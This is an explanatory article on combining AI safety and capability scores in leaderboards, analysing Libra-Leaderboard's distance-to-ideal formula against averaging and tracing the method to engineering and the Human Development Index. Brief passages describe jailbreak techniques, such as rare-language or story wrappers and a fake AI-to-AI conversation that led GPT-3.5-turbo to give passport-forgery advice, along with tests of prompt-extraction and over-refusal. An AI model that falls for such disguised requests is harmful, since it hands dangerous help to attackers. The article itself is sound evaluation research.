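# Combining safety and capability scores in AI model rankings: distance to an ideal point versus averaging

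## What goes into a ranking that covers both safety and capability?

People who choose between large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) rely on public rankings. Most rankings measure capability, meaning how well a model solves mathematics problems, writes code or answers questions about medicine. Some measure safety, meaning how a model responds to dangerous requests and to attackers who try to trick it. A few combine both into one number, called a composite score, and sort the models by it.

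Rankings usually combine safety and capability scores with a simple average. Libra-Leaderboard, which the Abu Dhabi company LibrAI launched in December 2024, instead bases a model's overall score on how far its results are from a perfect result on both, so a model that is strong on one and weak on the other ends up lower than it would under averaging. The formula is the last in a series of decisions, and the earlier ones can matter just as much.

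### Benchmarks, metrics and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions together with a method for marking the answers. A metric is the number that the marking produces. Two of the plainest metrics appear in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The experimenters put K questions to a model, mark each response 1 or 0, and divide the total by K:

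pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

Here each p is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The safety metric, safe@1, has the same form, except that p is 1 for a response that a second AI model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judges safe. A model that answers 190 of 200 questions correctly scores 0.95 for accuracy, and one that responds safely to 130 of 200 risky prompts scores 0.65 for safety. Both scores are proportions, but a mathematics answer is right or wrong, whereas the safety of a reply about household poisons depends partly on the criteria the marking model applies.

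A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such metrics. Examples in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) include the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model the same questions in the same order, and HELM, a family of leaderboards with separate tables for safety and for medical tasks. On LMArena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a rating system like the one used in chess. Unlike a share of correct answers, which can't exceed 1, a chess-style rating has no maximum, which is a problem for formulas that need a "perfect" score.

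Safety scores take more explaining than capability scores because a safe model has to do several things that can conflict. It should refuse harmful requests, including those an attacker has disguised, for instance by translating them into a rare language or wrapping them in a story. In Libra-Leaderboard's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo gave advice on faking a passport when the question came with an invented conversation between two AI systems. A safe model should also answer harmless questions that only sound alarming, and safety scores need to test for this because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

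### Why publishers want one number

Leaderboards are popular because they give a quick overview, and two separate scores often don't produce a single ranking. Some researchers are visibly reluctant to provide one combined score. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of attacks that bypass models' safeguards, includes a composite "for readers who want one number" under a heading that labels it descriptive only.

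Li, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that leaderboards influence what developers work on, and that most reward capability and overlook safety. They built Libra-Leaderboard to count safety towards the overall score, so that developers who want to rank higher have a reason to improve safety.

Combining scores into one number loses detail. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models in education, has an overall score and four module scores, one of them for safety. Six of its models are statistically indistinguishable on the overall score, but their safety scores span 19.5 points. A school that compared only overall scores would miss this difference.

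### Four choices behind every composite

A model's rank can depend heavily on which metrics are included. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, has an overall score built from seven dimensions and a combined-risk score built from two of them, clinical judgement and risk exploration. GPT-5.5 leads on the overall score and Claude Fable 5 on combined risk. Out of 125 entries, one configuration of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranks 91st overall and 41st on combined risk. The leading entries on the overall score are 0.01 points apart, while the combined-risk scores span 43.72 points.

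Choosing metrics also means choosing what to test. For AI agents, which act through tools over many steps, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that a score belongs to the whole configuration, including the surrounding software, tools and budget, and that crediting it to the model alone takes extra evidence. Some scores may also be missing and have to be estimated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, and 13 of the 70 entries are estimates.

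**Normalisation** puts metrics with different units on a common scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures security by what it would cost an attacker to reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a capability index on which Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144.34 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.22. Averaging the cost with the index score directly would make no sense. A common solution is min–max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score in the group from each score and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 (or 100). A model's scaled score therefore depends on which other models are in the group. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, the best of the twelve models on each sub-score gets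 100, however safe it is in absolute terms.

A weight is the number in the formula meant to set how much a metric counts. Even equal weights depend on how somebody grouped the tests. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) bases its capability score on six domains, including coding, mathematics and agentic tasks. It averages the benchmarks within each domain and then gives each domain a weight of one sixth. A benchmark in a domain with five of them therefore carries 1/30 of the total, while a benchmark in a domain with two carries 1/12. Overlap between metrics can also change their influence unintentionally. Two of the four sub-scores in the jailbreak composite correlate at 0.996, so in effect the composite counts the success rate of attacks twice, as the study notes.

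The **aggregation rule** is the formula that turns the separate scores into the composite. The simple average adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean, which the jailbreak study uses, takes the nth root of the product of n scores, so a zero on any one of them makes the composite zero. Libra-Leaderboard's rule measures distance from the ideal point (1, 1), the best possible result on both metrics.

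### Where a formula has to take sides

Some models can be compared without a formula. Each model's scores can be written as a pair, with safety first and capability second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from a model at (0.70, 0.80) to one at (0.75, 0.80) is a Pareto improvement, a change that raises at least one metric and lowers none. The simple average, the geometric mean and the distance rule all rank the second model higher.

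If model A scores 0.65 on safety and 0.95 on capability, and model B scores 0.90 and 0.60, then B is safer by 0.25 and less capable by 0.35, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Anyone who prefers B must accept an exchange rate of at least 1.4 points of capability for each point of safety, and anyone who prefers A must think safety is worth less than that. More testing would make the four scores more precise but wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about what matters and for whom. A firm that summarises its own public reports might reasonably choose A, while a helpline for teenagers might reasonably choose B.

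An equally weighted average scores A at 0.80 and B at 0.75, counting a point of safety the same as a point of capability. If safety gets more than about 58% of the weight, B ranks first.

Two models are easy to rank when one is both safer and more capable. Harder comparisons, where one model is safer and the other more capable, are common among the nine models in *ELBench*. Across those models, safety correlates at −0.83 with the module on basic education and at −0.35 with general capability. Nine models is a small sample, and another benchmark could show a different pattern.

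### Libra-Leaderboard's design and data

LibrAI, a start-up that grew out of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, gives each model on its leaderboard a capability score, a safety score and an overall score. Haonan Li, LibrAI's chief technology officer, says in MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) that the overall score "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores". The first release covers 26 models from 14 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, although the paper's charts list only 25.

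The safety score uses 57 datasets, more than 40 of them introduced after 2023. LibrAI's team made ten of the datasets by applying known attack methods. Other AI models grade the answers for 42 datasets, and simpler tools such as text matching grade most of the rest. Li and colleagues sort the datasets into four types of very different sizes. The table gives the number of datasets of each type and the scores of two leading models, with the scores averaged in two ways at the bottom.

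| Task type | Datasets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct risky prompts (plainly unsafe questions) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial attacks (disguised or manipulated questions) | 18 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Instruction hierarchy attacks (attempts to override earlier instructions) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Over-sensitivity (harmless questions a model may wrongly refuse) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
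| Average over the 57 datasets | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Average over the four types | | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Which model ranks as safest depends on how the safety scores are averaged, even before capability is included. Counting every dataset equally puts Claude 3.5 Haiku first. Counting every type equally puts GPT-4o first, because the four instruction-hierarchy datasets then carry a quarter of the weight instead of 7%. Claude's low score on that type comes mostly from one dataset, which tests whether a user can coax a model into revealing text it should keep secret. Claude scored 0.25 on it and GPT-4o scored 0.85. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, call Claude 3.5 Haiku the top-ranked model, which fits the average over datasets, but they do not state which average feeds the overall score. Some pairs keep the same order under both averages. For example, the November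 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo ranks above GPT-4o mini either way, because it matches it on over-sensitivity and beats it on the other three types.

The over-sensitivity category, by contrast, has only two of the 57 datasets. It makes up about 3.5% of the average over datasets, so a model could refuse many harmless requests with little effect on its score. A third relevant dataset, XSTest, tests for exaggerated caution but is grouped with direct risky prompts. Llama 3 8B scores 0.86 against adversarial attacks and 0.50 on over-sensitivity.

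The datasets also differ in how well they separate models. Average scores run from 0.31 on the hardest to 0.99 on the easiest, and about a third of the datasets have averages above 0.9. These easy datasets raise every model's safety score but have little effect on the ranking. A handful of others account for much of the difference between models. On one set of adversarial questions, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 1.00 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.00.

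It is less clear how precise the individual scores are. The datasets range from 40 to 90,000 questions, but most of the published scores are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each model had answered 20 questions per dataset. If that guess is right, a single answer changes a model's score on a dataset by 0.05, and the 0.01 gaps between the top three models' averages across datasets mean very little.

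### The capability score and the leaderboard's present state

Li and colleagues explain much less about the capability half of their overall score. All 57 datasets they list are safety tasks. They plot each model's capability and include it in the overall score, but they do not name the benchmarks behind it or explain how they normalised and weighted them. *When AI Agents Collude Online* does explain how it calculates its capability score, so a reader who dislikes the equal weights can change them and see how the results differ.

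The omission matters because capability varies more than safety among these models. The capability axis of Libra's chart is marked from 20 to 90 and the safety axis from 55 to 85. In a simple average, the metric with the wider spread has more influence on the order. Safety varies more in *EvalSafetyGap*, where capability is between 0.86 and 0.92 for all ten models and composite safety is between about 0.43 and 0.78, so averaging the two gives something close to a safety ranking. Libra's overall ranking therefore probably depends a good deal on its capability scores, which readers cannot check from the paper.

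The missing details of how the capability score is calculated may be in the leaderboard's code. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based LibrAI creates LLM leaderboard for AI safety* describes a public repository, Libra-Eval, that holds the leaderboard's data and evaluation code. However, Li and colleagues present Libra-Eval as a framework for evaluating safety, and neither the news report nor MBZUAI's article explains the capability score.

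It is also unclear whether the leaderboard is still running as planned. The plan was to test models on a fresh sample of the safety datasets every quarter and release the previous round's questions, so that developers could not train on the live test. Votes from a public "Safety Arena", where users try attacks on two anonymous models, were also meant to count towards the rankings, but the arena had too little data for the first release. The April 2025 conference version still reports that first release. LibrAI's undated research page links to the company's website, its papers and a 2025 tutorial, but does not mention the leaderboard. The published results therefore cover models from 2023 and 2024, several generations older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which lead *K-Bench*.

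## How is the distance-to-optimal score calculated, and how does it differ from an average?

LibrAI merges two numbers, a safety score s and a capability score c, each between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compare three formulas for doing this:

simple average = (s + c) / 2

root mean square = √((s² + c²) / 2)

distance score = 1 − √(((1 − s)² + (1 − c)²) / 2)

They use the third. Two hypothetical models show how the choice changes a ranking. Model P scores 0.65 on safety and 0.95 on capability, like model A in the earlier example, and model Q scores 0.77 on both.

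### Two models, three formulas

The simple average gives P (0.65 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.80 and Q 0.77, so P ranks first by 0.03.

The root mean square is the square root of the average of the squared scores. P's squares are 0.4225 and 0.9025, which average 0.6625, and the square root of that is about 0.81. Q stays at 0.77 because the root mean square of two equal scores is the same score. Squaring gives larger scores more weight, so P's 0.95 now counts for more than twice as much as its 0.65, and P's lead over Q grows to 0.04.

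The distance score applies the same steps to each model's shortfalls from a perfect result. P falls short by 0.35 on safety and 0.05 on capability. The squares are 0.1225 and 0.0025, their average is 0.0625, and the square root is 0.25. Subtracting that from 1 gives P a score of 0.75. Q falls short by 0.23 on both metrics, so it scores 0.77 and ranks first by 0.02. Squaring still gives extra weight to large numbers, but now the large number is P's safety shortfall, which makes up 98% of P's sum of squares.

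This is an ordinary geometric distance. On a chart with safety on one axis and capability on the other, the straight line from P to the ideal point (1, 1) is √(0.35² + 0.05²), or about 0.354, long. The longest possible line, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is √2, or about 1.414, long. Dividing by √2 turns 0.354 into 0.25 and keeps every result between 0 and 1, which is why the formula has a 2 under the root. The root mean square is also a distance, but it is measured from the opposite corner, (0, 0), where a model fails every test.

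| | Simple average | Root mean square | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P (0.65, 0.95) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Model Q (0.77, 0.77) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safety score at which a model with perfect capability ties with Q | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

### Lines of equal score

Li and colleagues illustrate the formulas with contour lines, where all models on the same line have the same composite score.

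For the simple average, the lines are straight and slope down at 45 degrees. P's line runs through (0.60, 1.00), (0.70, 0.90) and (0.80, 0.80). One point of capability makes up for one point of safety everywhere on the chart, which Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

For the distance score, the lines are arcs of circles centred on (1, 1). P's arc crosses the diagonal at (0.75, 0.75) and reaches the edge of the chart, where capability is perfect, at a safety score of about 0.646. So a model with a distance score of 0.75 can't have a safety score below about 0.646, whereas a model with a simple average of 0.75 could have one as low as 0.50. Neither of a model's scores can be lower than 1 − √2 × (1 − D), where D is its distance score. This minimum falls as D falls and reaches zero when D is about 0.29, the distance score of a model with perfect capability and zero safety.

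Lines of equal score under the root mean square are also circular arcs, but their centre is (0, 0), so they bend the other way. As the last row of the table shows, a model with perfect capability needs a safety score of only 0.43 to tie with Q, compared with 0.54 under the average. Li and colleagues object that the root mean square "does not actively promote a balance", but this is too mild, because among models with the same average it ranks the most lopsided one first. *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (Szczęch and Susmaga, 2025) classifies the spread between a model's scores as lowering its rating when the formula measures distance from the best point and raising it when the formula measures distance from the worst.

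### The average minus a penalty

The distance score can be rewritten so that the average appears inside it. Call the average A and the gap between the two scores g. The lower score is then A − g/2 and the higher one is A + g/2, so the shortfalls are (1 − A) + g/2 and (1 − A) − g/2. Their squares are:

(1 − A)² + (1 − A)g + (g/2)²

(1 − A)² − (1 − A)g + (g/2)²

Adding them cancels the middle terms, and halving the sum leaves (1 − A)² + (g/2)². Therefore:

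D = 1 − √((1 − A)² + (g/2)²)

For P, 1 − A is 0.20 and g/2 is 0.15. Their squares add up to 0.0625, and the square root of that sum is 0.25, so D is 0.75, as before.

When the gap is zero, the root is 1 − A and the distance score D equals the average A. Any gap makes the root larger and the score smaller, so D never exceeds A. The same substitution turns the root mean square into √(A² + (g/2)²), so a gap raises that score.

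The score depends only on the average of safety and capability and the size of the gap between them, so it doesn't matter which is higher. A model at (0.95, 0.65), very safe but not very capable, gets the same 0.75 as P. The formula rewards balance, and it gives safety more weight than capability only when safety is the lower of the two.

P's penalty is 0.05, the difference between its average and its distance score. P ties with a model that scores 0.75 on both metrics under the distance rule, and with one that scores 0.80 on both under averaging. So the two rules rank P differently against a model with equal scores only when those scores are between 0.75 and 0.80, as Q's are. A model with 0.74 on both metrics ranks below P under either rule, and one with 0.81 on both ranks above it.

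Haonan Li goes further in MBZUAI's article, saying that a higher overall score reflects models in which capability and safety "are closely aligned". That doesn't follow from the formula, because a high enough average outweighs the penalty for a gap. For example, a model at (0.70, 1.00) has a gap of 0.30 but a distance score of 0.79, which puts it ahead of Q, a model with no gap.

### Why the same gap costs strong models more

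The size of the penalty depends on the average as well as the gap:

| Average of the two scores | Penalty for a gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.083 |

A small gap between the safety and capability scores puts the distance-to-optimal score only slightly below their average, and doubling the gap roughly quadruples this penalty. A gap of 0.30 lowers the score by 0.05 when the average is 0.80, but by only about 0.014 when the average is 0.20. When the gap g is small compared with 1 − A, where A is the average, the penalty is close to g² / (8(1 − A)), so it grows as A approaches 1.

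A gap between two scores moves a model sideways off the diagonal, the line where the scores are equal, and this adds more distance when the ideal point is near. Similarly, a five-metre step sideways takes someone about 1.2 metres further from a lamp post ten metres away, but only about 12 centimetres further from one a hundred metres away. The penalty for a given gap is largest when the higher score is perfect, and even then it is only about 0.21 times the gap. So with two metrics, a model's distance score is never more than 0.21 below its average.

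Mishra and Nathan (2017), in *A MANUSH or HUMANS characterisation of the Human Development Index*, study the United Nations index that combines health, education and income. They prove that under the distance rule, the same gaps between metrics bring a larger penalty as the average rises, for any number of metrics, and they treat this as an advantage. For example, a country at (0.1, 0.4, 0.7) has the same gaps as one at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), but the penalty is about 0.048 for the first and 0.057 for the second. They argue that gaps between health, education and income should shrink as a country develops, so a gap that persists at a higher level is worse.

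A similar argument applies to AI models, since weak safeguards can do more damage on a system that is good at many things. The drawback is that the distance rule deducts little from weak models. A model at (0.05, 0.35) fails nearly every safety test, but the rule takes only 0.014 off its average of 0.20. The geometric mean deducts more from weak models than from strong ones with the same gap between scores.

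### More than two metrics

With n metrics, the distance score is 1 minus the square root of the average squared shortfall. The sum of squares is divided by n, rather than by the 2 in the original formula, because the longest possible distance is now √n.

The identity also survives. Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, restate it for any number of metrics:

D = 1 − √((1 − mean)² + SD²)

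SD is the standard deviation of the model's own scores, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean. With two metrics, it equals half the gap between the two scores. The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The diagonal is the line on which all of a model's scores are equal. A perpendicular from the model's position to the diagonal has length SD, the segment from its foot to the ideal point has length 1 − mean, and the distance to the ideal is the hypotenuse of the triangle they form. All three lengths are divided by √n. A model with dozens of scores can therefore appear as a single point on a chart of mean against standard deviation.

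For example, averaging the scores from Libra-Leaderboard's four types of safety test gives GPT-4o 0.87 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.85. The distance formula gives them 0.86 and 0.83, a wider gap, because Claude scored only 0.71 on instruction hierarchy attacks.

TOPSIS, the ranking method that Susmaga and colleagues analyse, usually divides the distance from the worst point by the sum of the distances to the worst and best points. This gives P 0.765 and Q 0.770, so Q still ranks narrowly first. Under this ratio, a spread between scores lowers the result when the average is above 0.5 and raises it when the average is below 0.5. LibrAI's formula uses only the best point, so a spread always lowers a model's score.

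### How strong should the penalty be?

Squaring the shortfalls is a choice, and Mishra and Nathan place it in a family of formulas with an adjustable exponent α:

1 − (((1 − x₁)^α + … + (1 − xₙ)^α) / n)^(1/α)

Each x is a score. With α = 1 the formula is the simple average, and with α = 2 it is the distance score. As α grows, the largest shortfall increasingly dominates the sum. At α = 10, P's safety shortfall contributes about 280 million times as much to the sum as its capability shortfall. As α goes to infinity, the composite approaches the worst score.

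| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Model Q | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Q overtakes P once the exponent α is a little above 1.5, so P would still rank first at 1.4. Li and colleagues compare only the three formulas above and give no reason for preferring 2 to 1.4 or 3. Mishra and Nathan do argue for values of 2 or more, because they think a country should direct its efforts towards its weakest areas at least in proportion to their shortfalls.

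The case of α = 1 also shows that using distance to an ideal point doesn't by itself penalise unevenness. Adding the shortfalls gives the Manhattan distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. By this measure, P is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 from the ideal point and Q is 0.46, so P is closer. Szczęch and Susmaga show that a distance-based ranking turns into an ordinary average when it uses Manhattan distance. The penalty comes from the squaring used to calculate straight-line distance.

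Engineers use the same family of distance formulas under the name compromise programming. At an exponent of 1, every point of shortfall counts the same, whichever measure it is on. At any exponent above 1, large shortfalls count disproportionately. *Assessing temporal complementarity between three variable energy sources* (2019), which applies the method to how well energy sources cover for one another, gives a rule of thumb that the largest shortfall has the greatest influence from an exponent of 2 upward, though the disproportionate effect begins as soon as the exponent exceeds 1.

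Szczęch and Susmaga adjust the penalty in another way. They think it unfortunate that the standard formula gives its users no control over how much the spread matters, so they add a number ε that stretches the circular arcs into ellipses. For two metrics this amounts to dividing the gap term by ε:

D = 1 − √((1 − A)² + (g/(2ε))²)

Setting ε to 1 gives the usual distance score, and larger values shrink the penalty until only the average is left. P ranks ahead of Q again once ε passes about 1.3, and at ε = 2 it scores 0.79.

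Values of ε below 1 make the penalty heavier, but they can also lower a model's score when the model improves. With ε = 0.7, P scores 0.707. If P's capability then rises from 0.95 to 1.00 while its safety stays at 0.65, its score drops to 0.695, because the wider gap lowers the score more than the higher average raises it. A ranking that penalizes a model for improving on one metric without getting worse on the other would be hard to defend. With two equally weighted metrics, the ordinary distance score has the heaviest penalty in the ε family that avoids this problem. Raising α also makes the penalty heavier, but with this method an improvement never lowers a model's score.

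### What averaging into groups hides

Libra-Leaderboard applies the distance formula only at the last step, to one safety score and one capability score. By then, results from the 57 safety datasets have already been averaged into the safety score, so the formula can't penalise a model for uneven results across them.

Suppose model X scores 0.95 on refusing plainly dangerous requests, 0.35 on resisting disguised ones, 0.70 on mathematics and 0.60 on coding. Its safety and capability averages are both 0.65, so it looks perfectly balanced and its distance score is 0.65. Applying the distance formula directly to all four scores gives 0.59. Model Y, which scores 0.62 on everything, gets 0.62 either way, so it ranks below X when the scores are first averaged by group and above X when they are not. Averaging by group keeps the difference between the safety and capability averages but discards the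 differences within each group, which account for all of X's unevenness.

The dataset scores published by Li and colleagues show this in real models. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 0.90 over the 57 safety datasets, and the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.89. Applying the distance formula to the same 57 scores reverses the order, with 0.83 for Claude and 0.84 for the GPT-4 model, because Claude scored only 0.25 on the secret-text dataset. That dataset accounts for 13% of Claude's total shortfall but 33% of its squared shortfall. If Claude had matched the GPT-4 model's 0.70 on it, Claude would have stayed ahead with 0.85. Leads of 0.01 mean little here, but the 0.25 is a large, specific weakness that hardly affects an average over 57 datasets.

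Grouping metrics before averaging them doesn't always change a ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools on long financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the average of nine metrics. As a check, it also groups the metrics into those that a program calculates and those that another AI model judges, and gives each group half the weight. Only one of the 78 possible pairs of models, in the middle of the table, swap places. Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree, is therefore (77 − 1) / 78 = 0.974. This is reassuring about the weights, but *FinTrace* averages both within and between the groups, so the check can't show how a penalty for uneven scores would change the ranking.

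Applying the distance formula to all scores at once gives more weight to the group with more metrics. On a leaderboard with 57 safety datasets and six capability benchmarks, safety would make up 90% of the total. A publisher can avoid this by applying the formula first within each group and then to the two results. For model X, this gives 0.54 for safety and 0.65 for capability, which combine to 0.59, the same as the direct calculation on all four scores. When the groups differ in size, the two-step version still weights safety and capability equally, and a very low score on a single dataset still lowers the model's final score more than it would in an average.

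## Where did the method come from, and what was learned from earlier uses?

LibrAI's formula is about fifty years older than its leaderboard. It began in control engineering, spread to management science and development economics, and reached AI through research on biased text classifiers. Some of the problems found in those earlier uses also affect AI leaderboards.

### Choosing the option nearest an impossible one

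In 1971 the Georgian control theorist Mindia Salukvadze published a method for planning a trajectory with several competing goals. For example, an aircraft should arrive quickly and burn little fuel, but the quickest route is usually not the one that burns the least. Salukvadze's method finds the shortest possible time and the lowest possible fuel use separately, then picks the real route whose results are closest to an imaginary route that achieves both. The scales used for time and fuel determine how many litres of fuel a minute is worth, even though nobody has to decide this in advance.

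Po-Lung Yu, a management scientist, applied the idea to group decisions in 1973. Each member of a committee has a favourite outcome, and Yu's utopia point is an imaginary decision that gives everyone their favourite. A member's regret is how far the committee's actual decision falls short of their favourite. Yu combined the regrets using an adjustable exponent, the same α that Mishra and Nathan later used. The choice of α determines whether the committee minimises its total regret or the regret of its unhappiest member.

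Milan Zeleny, who worked with Yu, called the approach compromise programming, and in 1974 he described a version called the method of the displaced ideal. His ideal point consists of the best values among the available options, so it can move when an option appears or disappears. If the cheapest flat on a shortlist is rented to someone else, the lowest available price goes up, and the order of the remaining flats can change. LibrAI's ideal point is always (1, 1), so a new model doesn't move it.

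TOPSIS, which Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced in 1981, added a second reference point. The method starts with a table with a row for each option and a column for each metric. It divides each column by the square root of the sum of its squares, which removes the units, and multiplies the column by a weight. The best values in the columns form the ideal point, the worst values form an opposite point, and an option's score depends on its distance from both.

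The second reference point in TOPSIS reduces the penalty for model P's uneven scores. Under LibrAI's formula, P ties with a model that scores 0.75 on both safety and capability, but under TOPSIS P beats it by 0.765 to 0.75.

### Ranking countries by distance from the ideal

The most thorough public debate about the distance rule concerned the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines health, education and income, and many governments track their ranking in it.

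The first version of the Human Development Index was already a kind of distance from an ideal. *Methodological Developments in Human Development Literature* (Nayak, 2013) describes how UNDP calculated it for 130 countries. For each of three dimensions, UNDP divided a country's shortfall from the maximum by the range between the minimum and the maximum. For life expectancy, the limits were 41.8 and 78.4 years, so a country at 60 years had a shortfall of about 0.50. UNDP averaged the three shortfalls and subtracted the result from 1. This is the distance score with an exponent of 1, which is a simple average.

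Critics objected that averaging lets income make up for illness at a constant rate. In 1998, Ambuj Sagar and Adil Najam proposed multiplying the three scores instead, because they saw each dimension as essential. That year, Farhad Noorbakhsh proposed an index based on straight-line distance from the best country, using standardised scores. Noorbakhsh also compared rankings from the simple average, principal component analysis (which derives weights from the correlations in the data) and the Borda method (which awards points for rank). According to Nayak, the rankings were very similar, which Noorbakhsh counted in favour of the existing index.

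Nathan, Mishra and Reddy (2008), in *An Alternative approach to measure HDI*, kept UNDP's three dimensions but combined them with the distance score, which LibrAI later applied to two metrics. They called it the displaced ideal method, after Zeleny, although their ideal comes from UNDP's maximum values and stays the same when the list of countries changes. They argued that stagnation in a country's weakest dimension should cause more concern than stagnation in the others.

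Switching from averaging to distance from an ideal point most affects countries with uneven scores across the three dimensions. South Africa and India illustrate this, using approximate scores from the Human Development Report 2006, which Nathan and colleagues also used for their illustration. AIDS had cut South Africa's life expectancy to about 47 years, while India had similar scores in all three dimensions.

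| | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|
| Health, education, income | 0.37, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.64, 0.61, 0.58 |
| Simple average | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Distance score | 0.60 | 0.61 |

South Africa ranks higher than India under the average and, narrowly, under the geometric mean. The distance score ranks India higher because South Africa's health shortfall of 0.63 accounts for more than four fifths of its sum of squared shortfalls. UNDP's table had four countries between the two.

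Mishra and Nathan (2008), in *On A Class of Human Development Index Measures*, ranked 177 countries with exponents of 1, 2 and 3 to show how each country's place changed as the penalty grew. In a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *An analysis of the ranking of the lowest developed countries*, De Jong compared the 1990 index with five alternatives, including the displaced ideal version, and found that the countries at the bottom rose by only a few places on average. That is weak evidence about the distance rule, since most of the alternatives also changed the data or the scaling, and an average over the poorest countries can hide large moves like a reversal between South Africa and India.

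The distance rule also gives a country a direction to move in. In *Progress in Human Development*, Nathan and Mishra (2010) followed 127 countries from 1990 to 2004 and penalised those that departed from an ideal path.

### How much is a year of life worth?

In 2010, UNDP replaced the simple average in its Human Development Index with the geometric mean rather than the displaced ideal. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this change arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. Mishra and Nathan kept arguing for the displaced ideal, a distance rule that they think satisfies more of the properties such an index should have.

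Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, soon objected to the new formula. He asked how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The answer was about 50 cents a year in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in Qatar. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom of UNDP's scale, so its income score was close to zero, and a tiny rise in income increased that score by a large proportion. Because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, a poor country whose health system was collapsing could climb the index with a little economic growth. Ravallion complained that most readers would have no idea that the index implied this.

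*The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, used Ravallion's analysis to argue that the change to a geometric mean made Africa look worse, apparently by accident. The geometric mean lowers the results most for countries with a score near zero, and many of the poorest countries are in Africa.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied in 2011 that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. They said it includes income only as a stand-in for capabilities other than health and education. On that view, the index doesn't put a price on life, and expressing its trade-offs in dollars is a misreading. Eduardo Zambrano, an economist who had worked on an axiomatic basis for the index, published another response in 2016 that treats the trade-offs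 as a paradox and proposes a resolution.

The reply is fair about what the index is for, but it doesn't remove the exchange rates. A government that wants to rise in the ranking can still do so with a small gain in income and a loss in health. How much of the problem comes from the combining rule is a separate matter, and a calculation helps to answer it. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set the income limits at $100 and $75,000 a year, and the index uses logarithms of income. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so losing one year lowers the health score by 1/65, or 0.015. Under each rule, the income score has to rise by a different amount to make up for it:

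- simple average: 0.015
- geometric mean: 0.015 × income score / health score
- distance score: 0.015 × health shortfall / income shortfall

A poor country with an income of $500 and a life expectancy of 60 scores 0.24 for income and 0.62 for health. A rich country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80 scores 0.94 and 0.92. Converting the income scores back into dollars gives the approximate extra income per person that offsets the loss of one year of life:

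| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | $51 | $5,100 |
| Geometric mean | $20 | $5,200 |
| Distance score | $26 | $6,400 |

Even under the simple average, a year of life is worth a hundred times more in the rich country, because the logarithm counts a 1% rise in income the same everywhere. The geometric mean cuts the poor country's figure by more than half and leaves the rich country's almost unchanged. The distance score has nearly the same effect on the poor country's figure and raises the rich country's, so Ravallion could have made much the same objection to it. Both rules penalise uneven scores, and the poor country scores lowest on income, so both make income more valuable there compared with health.

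LibrAI's formula has exchange rates too. For model P, which falls short by 0.35 on safety and 0.05 on capability, a small gain in safety is worth seven times as much as an equal gain in capability. Li and colleagues don't give any rates. Because they don't explain their capability score, readers can't work out how many correct answers make up for one unsafe reply.

### Accuracy against fairness

The distance rule came to LibrAI from research on bias in language software. Xudong Han and Timothy Baldwin, who co-wrote the Libra-Leaderboard paper, had used it with Trevor Cohn of the University of Melbourne to compare text classifiers.

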